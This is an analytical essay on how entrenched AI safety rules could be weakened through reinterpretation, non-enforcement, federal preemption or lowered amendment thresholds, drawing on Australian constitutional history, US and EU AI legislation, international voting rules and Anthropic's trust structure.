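AI companies might not need to win a referendum to weaken a safety rule. The case for a double majority depends on opponents having to amend the charter, but a rule can lose its force while its text stays the same. Judges can reinterpret it, or a government can stop enforcing it. A national parliament can override a charter that a state adopted. If the amendment clause is easier to change than the rules it protects, opponents can lower the threshold first and then amend the rules.

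### How judges gave Parliament a power that voters had refused

The Australian Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament can make laws, and on industrial relations it mentions only conciliation and arbitration, in which an outsider helps to settle a dispute, and only for disputes that cross state borders. Governments that wanted to set wages and conditions directly therefore asked voters for more power. Voters narrowly refused in 1913. In 1926, 43.50 per cent voted Yes to a proposal on industry and commerce, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table of Australian Referendum Results*. The 1946 proposal on industrial employment won the national vote but only three states.

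Parliament can also make laws about foreign corporations and about trading or financial corporations formed in Australia. The High Court at first read this "corporations power" narrowly. In a 1908 case, Justice Higgins warned that a wide reading would let Parliament ban atheists or Baptists from being company officers. The court began to change its approach in 1920, when it stopped assuming that the Constitution reserved certain subjects for the states. In *New South Wales v Commonwealth*, a note on the case that later settled the matter, Blackshield writes that a 1971 decision rescued the corporations power "from oblivion". In 1990 the court unexpectedly held that the power did not let Parliament control how companies are formed.

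In 2005 Australia's conservative federal government used the corporations power to pass the Work Choices Act, which reduced the number of guaranteed employee entitlements and overrode a range of state workplace laws. The Act defined employers to include any corporation covered by the power, so it reached most employees in the country. Five states and several trade unions challenged it, arguing among other things that voters had repeatedly refused to give Parliament the power to do this and that the court should not grant it by interpretation. The High Court's judgment in *New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006) lists the relevance of failed referendums among the issues in the case. The court upheld the Act by five votes to two. Crennan, who later gave the speech on section 128, was one of the five.

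Sixty years after the state count blocked the 1946 proposal, five judges thus gave Parliament much of the power it had sought.

The court had reasons not to treat a failed referendum as a guide to what the Constitution means. People vote No because they dislike the government or think Parliament already has enough power. And if a lost vote narrowed the Constitution, a government could accidentally reduce its powers by asking for more. But the plaintiffs also had a point, because asking voters for a power makes little difference if judges can later find it in the existing text.

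Legal scholars disagreed about how big a change this was. Aroney (2008), in *Constitutional Choices in the Work Choices Case*, reports that Greg Craven called the decision "a shipwreck of Titanic proportions", while George Williams found it "very orthodox". Aroney thinks both views are partly right. The judgment followed from earlier cases, but the text had not forced the court to decide those cases as it did. The court could equally have read the limited power over industrial disputes as the only power Parliament had in that field, and there is evidence that the framers weren't willing to grant any other. On this account, the meaning of the Constitution changed over almost a century, in steps that each looked like ordinary legal reasoning, so opponents never had a single moment at which to demand a referendum.

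Blackshield suggests that voters provided the check themselves when they removed the government in November 2007. The new Labor government replaced Work Choices in 2009, but its own law also relied on the corporations power, and the court's reading of that power stayed in place for every later government.

### Vague words in a safety charter

An AI charter would be at least as open to reinterpretation, because its central terms have no long history in the courts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress that tries to define one such term precisely. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

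The numbers in this definition leave little room for argument, but courts could interpret "foreseeable" and "material" in different ways. Suppose a charter entrenched the definition and a company wanted to release a model that might help someone attack a power grid in a new way. If a court decided that a harm is foreseeable only when something similar has happened before, the company could release the model. If the court accepted experts' forecasts as enough, the company would have to deal with the risk first. Either ruling could change the charter's practical effect more than most amendments would, without requiring anyone's vote.

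Reinterpretation can also make rules stronger. Australian voters rejected all 17 proposals to increase federal power over the economy, and the federal Parliament would have much less power over companies today without the court's wider reading. If a double majority blocks changes that a charter needs, flexible interpretation may be the main way the charter keeps up with the technology, so it would be a mistake to try to fix the meaning of every word.

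Who chooses the interpreters matters more. In Australia the federal government appoints the High Court's judges, and section 128 places no limit on whom it picks. If a panel of five interpreted an AI charter and a simple majority of ministers could appoint its members, companies would need to influence only three appointments. A charter should therefore protect the method of appointment as strongly as the safety rules. It could also require interpreters to resolve doubts in favour of the people the rules protect, although a panel that wanted to help the industry could probably get round that too. Deliberately leaving technical definitions to an expert body is different, because the charter then openly specifies who may change them.

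### A duty that nobody enforces

Section 101 of the Australian Constitution says that there "shall be" an Inter-State Commission to enforce the rules on trade between the states. Parliament set one up, and it started work in 1913. The High Court ruled in 1915 that it could not act as a court, and when its members' terms ended in 1920, the government appointed nobody to replace them. A later government revived the commission in the 1980s, but it lasted only a few years. Section 101 can be amended only by a double majority, yet the body it requires has not existed for most of the country's history.

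An entrenched AI safety duty could fail in the same way, because enforcement depends on budgets and appointments that a government can change without a referendum. The size of the penalty also matters. According to Roll Call, the draft bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. Its strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. A year of fines at the maximum rate would come to about 73 per cent of revenue for a company just over that threshold, but less than 1 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

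A budget cut could weaken such a rule. Suppose a safety test would delay a model by 30 days and cost its developer $10 million a day in lost sales. Skipping the test is worth $300 million. If the regulator takes 100 days to stop the violation, the largest possible fine is $100 million, so the company gains from skipping the test even if it is certain to be caught. If cuts leave the regulator able to catch only one violation in ten, the expected fine falls to $10 million. The company might still obey for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, but the fine would hardly deter it.

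A power to stop the release would deter it much more. Senate negotiators were working on one in September 2026, according to a Reuters story cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted to require developers to work with government experts. If companies ran the tests alone, a regulator that wanted to avoid a confrontation could accept their results and truthfully say it had enforced the law.

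A charter can make this harder by letting people outside the regulator enforce it. The House draft would let state attorneys general enforce its standards. A regulator also needs to hear when its rules are broken. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that a later version of the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

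An entrenched duty keeps some value even when nobody enforces it. A government that wanted an Inter-State Commission again could appoint one without asking the voters, because the duty to have one was still in the text. If opponents had removed that duty, restoring it would have taken another double majority.

### National laws that override state AI rules

Preemption occurs when national law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over any conflicting state law, including a state's constitution. California could write AI safety rules into its constitution and require a majority of voters and a majority of counties to change them, but an ordinary Act of Congress could still override them. Australia's Constitution has a similar rule, under which the Work Choices Act displaced state workplace laws. American courts also apply a later Act of Congress over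 an earlier conflicting treaty.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules, which is a reasonable concern for a product sold nationwide. The dispute is mostly about what replaces the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the moratorium would have replaced all state laws aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

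President Donald Trump tried another approach in December 2025, with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't normally override state law by itself, so the order also called for a proposal to Congress, which came in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", another phrase whose meaning would depend on who interpreted it.

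In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the bill with the $1 million fines. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Unlike the moratorium, it included national safety duties for the largest developers.

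Even so, some rules would become weaker. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gives two examples from California. One state law makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would exempt open-source developers and small companies from such reporting. The other requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would replace part of that law with voluntary standards. Companies could then ignore a duty that California had imposed, even though neither Californians nor their legislature had voted to remove it.

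The same document says the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for the most advanced models. New York's is the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call the bill would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The preemption would expire after three years, but Congress could extend it. LawAI also opposed the draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

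Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). ARI considered the bill an improvement, but it still preempted state safeguards. The draft under discussion in the Senate in September would also override state AI laws, but in return it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

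A state can do little through its own amendment procedure to protect its AI rules from a federal law that overrides them. It can argue in court that the federal law is invalid or doesn't apply. For example, it could dispute where development ends and deployment begins, since a test that a developer must run before release could count as either. Otherwise it has to rely on its representatives in Congress.

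### How far the Senate protected the states

Each state has two senators, whatever its population, so the Senate resembles the state count in a double majority. The House, where seats depend on population, passed the moratorium and the Senate removed it, which looks like a second majority working as it should.

The vote count doesn't support that explanation, because any way of sharing out the seats would have produced the same result. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. If each senator's vote had counted for half of their state's population, about 98 per cent of the weighted vote would still have been for removing it.

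Senators also opposed preemption less strongly than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, fell apart. The House had never voted on the moratorium separately. It was one clause in a huge budget bill that passed by a single vote, and the House later accepted the Senate's version without it. The most important difference between the chambers was probably that senators had to vote publicly on the clause by itself, after many state attorneys general and Republican governors had objected to it. Equal representation may have made senators more attentive to those officials, but senators would have heard from them anyway.

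The states' equal representation in the Senate could decide a closer vote. The 26 least populous states have less than a fifth of the country's people but elect 52 of the 100 senators. Those senators could block a federal override of state AI laws that most Americans supported, or help pass one that most Americans opposed. Equal representation also did not stop Senate leaders from drafting a new preemption bill in 2026, in talks run by Cruz and two other senators.

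### Lowering the threshold first

Suppose changing a safety rule requires a double majority, but changing the clause that sets this requirement takes only an ordinary law. Anyone who can pass an ordinary law can then repeal the clause first and the safety rule afterwards. The rule is only as well protected as the lower of the two thresholds allows, so an amendment clause has to be at least as hard to change as anything it protects.

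New South Wales tested this principle between 1929 and 1932. The Labor Party wanted to abolish the state's upper house, the Legislative Council, and had come close under Jack Lang in 1926. Thomas Bavin's conservative government responded by adding section 7A to the state constitution. Under this section, the Council could not be abolished unless a majority of voters approved the bill in a referendum, held at least two months after both houses had passed it. Subsection 6 applied the same requirement to any bill to repeal or amend section 7A itself. According to Kildea, this was the first use of a referendum in Australia to entrench part of a state constitution.

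Section 7A came into force on 1 October 1930, and Lang won an election later that month. Both houses then passed two bills, one repealing section 7A and the other abolishing the Council, and the government did not plan a referendum on either. Two members of the Council went to court to stop ministers from presenting the bills for royal assent.

In the High Court of Australia case *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931), Lang's lawyers argued that no parliament could prevent a later one from changing its mind, and that a compulsory referendum made Parliament's will subordinate to that of an outsider, the electorate. They accepted that the rest of section 7A would have been valid without subsection 6, because Parliament could then have repealed the section at any time.

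The court ruled against Lang by three votes to two. The majority relied on a British Act of 1865, which let the state's parliament change its own constitution and powers, but only in the "manner and form" that the law required. Section 7A required a referendum, so the Act bound Parliament to hold one. The Privy Council, the court in London that heard final appeals from Australia, upheld the decision in 1932. Kildea notes that every state except Tasmania later copied the device.

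Lang's side had the stronger argument about how the referendum requirement was introduced. Bavin's government imposed it by an ordinary law, without a referendum, shortly before an election that it lost. An outgoing government friendly to AI companies could entrench weak safety rules in the same way. A charter can prevent this by requiring any new entrenchment to win the same majorities that it would impose on later changes. In New South Wales the harm was limited, because Lang could still have abolished the Council with a simple majority of the voters. Voters rejected abolition when another government finally put it to them in 1961.

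Queensland had no such protection for its upper house. Its voters rejected abolition in 1917, but the Labor government appointed enough supporters of abolition to the chamber for it to vote itself out of existence in 1922.

The wording of a self-protecting clause matters too. Johnston (2017), in *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet*, discusses a Western Australian law on electoral districts that required an absolute majority in each house for changes to the system. The clause referred to bills to "amend" the law, so the government tried to repeal it and put new rules in a different Act. The High Court stopped this in 2003 by treating the repeal as an amendment. Johnston writes that the decision reversed a 25-year trend of treating such limits as no significant restraint on the state's parliament. A drafter would do better to name both repeal and amendment, as subsection 6 did, than to rely on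 a court to read "amend" broadly.

The New South Wales method would probably not work for AI safety rules in an Australian state. The Australia Act 1986 has since replaced the British Act, but the principle still applies only to laws about the constitution, powers and procedure of the state's parliament. A rule about testing AI models isn't one of these, so a later parliament could probably repeal it by an ordinary law even if the rule prohibited repeal. A rule can protect itself when a higher law requires the courts to enforce that protection, but a treaty between sovereign countries usually has no such law above it.

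Section 128 is part of the national constitution and applies to changes to itself, so Gough Whitlam's Labor government had to follow it in 1974 when it asked voters to reduce the number of states needed to approve an amendment from four to three. The same proposal would have given people in the territories a vote in referendums. It won 47.99 per cent of the national vote and a majority only in New South Wales. On the same day, voters re-elected the government. If an ordinary law could have changed section 128, Whitlam's victory might have been enough to lower the threshold.

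The territories' part of the proposal was much more popular by itself and passed easily in 1977. Combining it with a lower threshold may have been meant to make the package more attractive, but it also gave people another reason to vote No.

An ordinary law can make section 128 of the Australian Constitution easier to meet. The federal Parliament can add a seventh state, and an amendment would still need majorities in only four. Parliament has never done this, and voters in the Northern Territory narrowly rejected statehood in 1998. An international AI charter would probably admit new members much more often. If its council could admit them by a simple majority, a group of countries that wanted weaker rules could bring in enough allies to get the required majority of members without changing the amendment clause.

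## Whom the second majority should represent

The argument for a double majority assumes that an interested party cannot easily capture both majorities, which depends on how independent the two counts are. If the same people decide both, a campaign that wins one count will usually win the other. A second count best protects a safety rule when its voters have different interests, sources of information, or campaign funders from the first group.

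### Independent votes and votes that move together

Suppose six countries govern an AI charter, and four of them must approve any change. A company wants to drop a sound safety test and has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one country. If the countries decide independently, the company wins over four or more only 7 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading report, it persuades either all of them or none, and it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as often as if only one country had to approve.

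| Proposal | Chance that each country approves | Chance of winning four of six, if independent | Chance if all six vote together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop a sound test | 30% | 7% | 30% |
| Add a needed test that most countries recognise as needed | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Add a needed test that most countries misjudge | 40% | 18% | 40% |

Independence among the six countries also makes a needed change more likely to pass if each country has more than about a 65 per cent chance of recognising the need for it, and less likely to pass if the chance is lower. Drafters can't assume that voters will recognise a needed change, since Australians rejected every proposal to give their Parliament more power over the economy.

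Requiring two separate bodies to approve an amendment can block good changes as well as bad ones. If each body has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a bad change, both will accept it 9 per cent of the time if they decide independently, and 30 per cent of the time if they always agree. But a needed change with an 80 per cent chance in each body passes only 64 per cent of the time if they decide independently. A second body is therefore worth having only if it stops many more bad proposals than good ones.

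Australia's national and state counts have been far from independent. Of 45 proposals, 13 won the national vote and eight won most states. If the counts had been unrelated, only two or three of those eight would also have won nationally, but all eight did. Swiss voters and cantons usually agree as well. This suggests that a lobby that persuaded most voters would usually win most of the states or other units too. It doesn't prove that one campaign could win both counts, because some of the agreement must come from the merits of the proposals rather than from shared campaigns.

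Separate voters are also not enough if one source supplies all their information. A developer that hid a dangerous test result from a parliament could hide it from a council of ministers at the same time. The same donors can also seek influence in both bodies, as they could in the American elections of 2026, when AI super PACs spent on races for both the House and the Senate.

### One government, two totals

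The Council of the European Union's voting rule resembles section 128 in counting both governments and people. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, lists the usual threshold as 55 per cent of the 27 members, or 15 governments, representing 65 per cent of the population.

The population requirement stops small countries from outvoting large ones, since the 15 least populous members have only about a seventh of the Union's people. The requirement for 15 governments keeps a few large countries from outvoting the rest, since the five most populous members have about two-thirds of the people. Under the treaties, at least four governments are also needed to block a law on population grounds. Germany, France and Italy therefore need a fourth country, even though together they have well over 35 per cent of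 the population.

However, each government votes only once, and that vote counts toward both totals. If a company persuades the German government to weaken a rule, it gains one of the 15 governments it needs and nearly a fifth of the Union's population, without having to persuade a second group of Germans. The two totals protect small and large countries from each other, but they add little protection against a lobby with access to ministers.

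The European Parliament, which must also approve most laws, is the more independent check. Citizens elect its members directly, and the members sit in party groups that cross national borders. But many of them belong to the same national parties as the ministers in the Council, and the same companies lobby both institutions.

### How the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI

In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The most important change concerned "high-risk" systems, which the Act permits but subjects to special duties. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

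The idea came partly from national leaders. The Commission proposed ten packages of simpler rules after EU leaders called for them, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission published the AI package in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

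The full Parliament followed on 16 June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted the law on 29 June, so governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population must have supported it. By then the main high-risk duties were due to take effect in less than five weeks.

| Provision | Original date | New date |
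| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The first delay is 16 months and the second is 12. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes several other changes. Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements to the machinery law. National authorities got until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision. Companies got a shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed.

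The package therefore loosened some rules and tightened others. A member of Parliament who wanted the ban on fake sexual images but opposed the delay had a single final vote covering both. This may explain some of the 174 abstentions, and some of the 423 supporters may also have disliked the delay.

### Repair or industry pressure

The delay has a reasonable explanation. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says businesses were worried about the August 2026 date because there were too few technical standards or guidelines. Under the Act, a company that follows an official European standard can presume it has met the matching legal duty. Without the standards, a small firm selling software for job applications would have had to guess how much testing was enough, and regulators in different countries might have disagreed. The Parliament said the postponement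 would prevent legal uncertainty.

The other explanation is that the industry got the delay it wanted. A company with a biased hiring system can now sell it for another 16 months before having to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EU politicians also defended the package by citing competitiveness and lower burdens, which appeal to business. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had already tried to weaken the Act while lawmakers were writing it.

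That is a motive and a pattern of behaviour, but not evidence that lobbying caused this delay. The privacy campaign group noyb made a stronger accusation about a related change to data protection law. noyb's *AI* says that governments approved the "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies. But that is a different law, and a fault in one part of a legislative programme doesn't prove that another part resulted from capture.

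Some critics wanted to loosen the Act further. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed the duties without fixing them. If industry had dictated the law, it would probably have asked for more than a postponement. But a company may prefer a delay to repeal because a delay attracts less opposition and can be followed by others.

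To tell repair from capture, an investigator would need to know when the standards could have been ready, how much harm the duties would have prevented in the meantime, and what companies told ministers in private. The design of the delay gives a small clue. The Commission first proposed that the duties start soon after it confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance were available, and no later than the two new dates. The final law made those dates the fixed start. This made planning easier for everyone, but it also let companies wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrived a year earlier.

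The voting rule counted a minister's vote for the delay the same way whether the minister cast it because the standards were missing or as a favour to a company. A higher threshold would have made the delay less likely to pass in either case. If it had blocked the omnibus, the duties would have started on 2 August 2026, which would have been good for the public if industry pressure was behind the delay and a mistake if the law needed repair.

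A higher threshold probably would not have blocked the law either. Of the members of Parliament who voted for or against it, 88 per cent were in favour. A two-thirds rule would have blocked it only if abstentions counted towards the total, because two-thirds of the 654 votes and abstentions is 436, which is 13 more than the law received. An AI charter would have to settle in advance how abstentions count. In the Council, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the law needs the support of 55 per cent of all members, whereas in the Parliament it normally helps neither side.

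### The exemption in Missouri's Amendment 4

Missouri's Amendment 4, which the legislature put on the ballot, raises a different problem. Its requirement to win all eight congressional districts would have applied only to amendments proposed by citizens. Amendments proposed by the legislature would still have needed only a simple statewide majority, according to NPR's *Some states will ask voters to make it harder to pass constitutional* (2026).

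The exemption could have made a citizens' amendment easier to remove than to restore. Suppose citizens wrote an AI safety duty into Missouri's constitution by winning all eight districts. The legislature could then ask voters to remove it, and 51 per cent of the statewide vote would be enough, even if large majorities in several districts voted against removal. To restore the duty, citizens would have to win every district again. A lobby that wanted the duty gone would naturally take its proposal to legislators.

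The legislature also draws the congressional districts, so it could influence the second count by moving their borders. Australian states are much safer units for this purpose because their borders are fixed and voters in the affected states help to protect them. An international AI charter that grouped its members into regions or blocs would need to specify who could redraw the groups.

One argument for tougher thresholds was the risk of capture. Robin Weisz, a Republican legislator who led an effort to require 60 per cent for constitutional amendments in North Dakota, told NPR that in a small state it doesn't take much money to influence an issue. Weisz also objected that legislators cannot adjust a policy once it is in the constitution. Opponents replied that politicians were changing the rules because they disliked what voters had chosen. Missouri's voters had recently expanded public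 health insurance and established a right to abortion, and NPR notes that neither measure won every district.

Weisz's point about money is a fair reason for a higher threshold, but it applies to legislators' proposals too. A company can fund a campaign for an amendment whether citizens or politicians put it on the ballot. Exempting one kind of proposal makes sense only if it has already passed another serious test. Proposals from Missouri's legislators do have to pass both chambers, but the same party may control both, and their members may hear from the same donors.

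The EU also makes the threshold depend on the proposer. If a proposal in the Council doesn't come from the Commission or the Union's foreign policy chief, the required share of member states usually rises from 55 to 72 per cent, or 20 governments. The difference is easier to defend there because the Commission is supposed to act for the whole Union, and every member state had to agree to the treaties that set the rule.

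People who propose a second count can often predict whom it will help. Missouri's legislature wanted to restrain citizens' initiatives, and the Swiss chamber that represents the cantons wanted a cantonal vote on the EU treaties. Their arguments may still be right, but anyone who proposes a second count for an AI charter should have to say whether their own amendments would face it.

Missouri's voters rejected Amendment 4, with 19.7 per cent in favour (Winger, 2026, *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*). The result left the simple majority in place for citizens' amendments (Kellogg, 2026, *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4*). In 1974 Australians had voted against making their own amendment rule easier to meet. The two results may mean that people distrust politicians who want to change the rules in either direction. They are only two votes, though,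 and Missourians might have accepted a milder rule, such as five districts out of eight, that also applied to amendments proposed by legislators.

### Members and their money

International organisations sometimes count governments once by number and again by how much they contribute. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly according to the size of their economies. An amendment to its founding agreement needs the approval of three-fifths of the members (115 of 191), who must together hold 85 per cent of the votes.

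The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, which gives it a veto, and Forethought notes that no other country has one. The 77 countries with the fewest votes could also block an amendment together, because only 114 members would be left to approve it. A lobby that wanted to keep an old rule would therefore target the United States, since influencing one government is easier than influencing 77.

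In 2010, the IMF's governors approved a package of reforms that would give emerging economies a larger share of the votes. The package included an amendment that needed American approval, which the US Congress did not give until December 2015. The reforms took effect the following month. In AI, a five-year delay could cover the whole period in which a new safety rule would have been useful.

A slightly lower threshold would have removed the veto. Forethought lists the amendment rule for the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries, as three-fifths of members with four-fifths of the votes. Under that rule, a member with 16.5 per cent of the votes would need allies to block an amendment. Drafters of an AI charter with weighted votes should compare any proposed threshold with the largest member's share.

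Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, had a more flexible arrangement. Forethought explains that the United States could have built the system alone in the 1960s but wanted the political benefits of working with others. Under the first agreements, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent of the total, so at least some European members had to agree. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the Americans could reach without European support. The rule therefore forced the Americans to negotiate for two months but did not let the Europeans block a decision permanently.

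A later agreement, which took effect in 1973, weighted votes by each member's use of the satellites. An amendment needed approval from two-thirds of the member states, and those states had to hold two-thirds of the investment shares. But if 85 per cent of the states approved, the amendment could take effect whatever their shares, an exception the IMF's rule lacks. The 1973 agreement thus protected the largest investors from an ordinary majority of smaller members but let nearly all the members together overrule them.

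For AI, the natural equivalent of an investment share would be a share of the world's computing power or of spending on AI. The second count would then represent different interests from the first, but probably the wrong ones. If a company wanted to loosen a limit on training, the countries with the most data centres would have the most votes in the second count, and many of them would be sympathetic. The ordinary count of members would have to stop the change. If other countries wanted to tighten the limit, the same wealthy countries could block them. A count by investment protects investors, which may persuade them to join, but it does little for people who face the risks without owning any of the computers.

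### Trustees and stockholders at Anthropic

Anthropic divides power between two groups with different members. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it holds a special share that lets it choose most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, the Trust is meant to help the company balance its goals as a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must consider its stated public purpose and the people it affects, as well as its stockholders' profits.

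The trustees have different interests from the stockholders, but they are less independent in other ways. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes its rules. The company chose the first trustees. The trustees choose their successors, but must consult the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms. They can ask the company for information and resources, but the company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets. If Anthropic's managers misjudged a model's dangers, the trustees might well be relying on the same mistaken reports.

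Morley and colleagues also describe three ways to change the Trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trustees gain the power to choose most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees.

The first method resembles a double majority, since both groups must consent. The third lets a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees, who can still stop a change that only a narrow majority wants. The required supermajority was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

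An override is reasonable because the trustees choose one another, and without some outside control a foolish or corrupt group could keep its power indefinitely. Morley and colleagues call the stockholders' power a failsafe. But stockholders mostly share one interest, in raising the value of their shares. If a safety commitment became very expensive, 85 per cent of them might agree to remove it as readily as 51 per cent would. A supermajority of citizens or countries is usually better evidence of broad support, because citizens and countries disagree about more things. For the same reason, Intelsat's exception for 85 per cent of states was less dangerous than an exception for 85 per cent of investment shares would have been.

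The Trust agreement is not public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation as of early October and found no way for stockholders to override the Trust. Under the certificate, the Trust's special share can become an ordinary one only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stockholders. The author concludes that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the Trust agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had examined an earlier version and likewise expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from the agreement.

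The planned share sale changes who the stockholders are. A new share belonging to the seven founders as a group will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. If that share counted towards a two-thirds majority of stockholders, the founders would need only a third of the other votes. With an 85 per cent threshold, they would need 70 per cent. Outside investors could not reach either threshold without the founders.

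Employees will also get a special class of shares. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) says these carry tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says they carry votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the override now depends mainly on two groups who work together every day.

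Employees could still act as a check, since they know more about the models than any outside investor and some joined because they care about safety. But founders hire and promote them, and many employees own shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. Those employees may have been right about the board, but they strengthened Altman's side when an independent check might have been most useful.

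Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' voting share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date. If most founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share splits the same way as public stockholders' votes, which would give ordinary investors much more influence.

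The Trust's power to choose most directors gives it a majority on the board only if it uses that power. In early October, loops found that the board had seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill, and that one of those four was vacant. This left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The Trust therefore had no majority until it filled the seat. An independent body also won't necessarily be especially concerned with safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

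### Choosing the second group

An AI charter could define its second group by interest instead of territory or money. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-ocean mining, does something like this. Its governing council needs a two-thirds majority for important decisions, and any of four blocs can stop them. The blocs are countries that use large amounts of the minerals, countries that invest in seabed mining, countries that export the same minerals from mines on land, and developing countries. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly counted two groups of countries separately.

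Blocs like these are harder to capture together, because a change that pleases the investors may hurt the exporters. But each bloc also has a veto. If an AI charter had one bloc for countries that host the leading developers and another for countries that only use their models, a company that wanted to weaken a rule would have to persuade both, and so would anyone who wanted to tighten it. If a single country hosted all the leading developers, it could block any amendment alone, just as it could under a host veto. Powerful countries may also refuse to join on such terms, as the Seabed Authority shows. According to Forethought, it failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting.

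Another possibility is a panel of citizens chosen by lot, who would vote separately from the governments. A company couldn't spend years cultivating the members, because nobody would know who they were until the draw. Few members would have jobs or investments that depended on the result. They would know little about AI at first, so whoever briefed them would have great influence. The panel would need its own budget and experts with access to the models. Otherwise the developer's staff might be the only people able to explain the risks, and the citizens would rely on the same evidence as the ministers they were supposed to check.

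## Keeping protected rules open to needed change

A second group of voters is useful only if it also approves needed changes to safety rules. In 1937 most Australian voters supported national safety rules for a new technology, but most states voted against them.

### Aircraft in a constitution written before flight

The framers of the Australian Constitution wrote it before the first powered flight, so they gave the federal Parliament no specific power over aviation. Parliament could regulate interstate and international flights as trade. It could also make laws to carry out treaties, including the Paris Convention of 1919 on air navigation. Neither power clearly covered a flight within one state.

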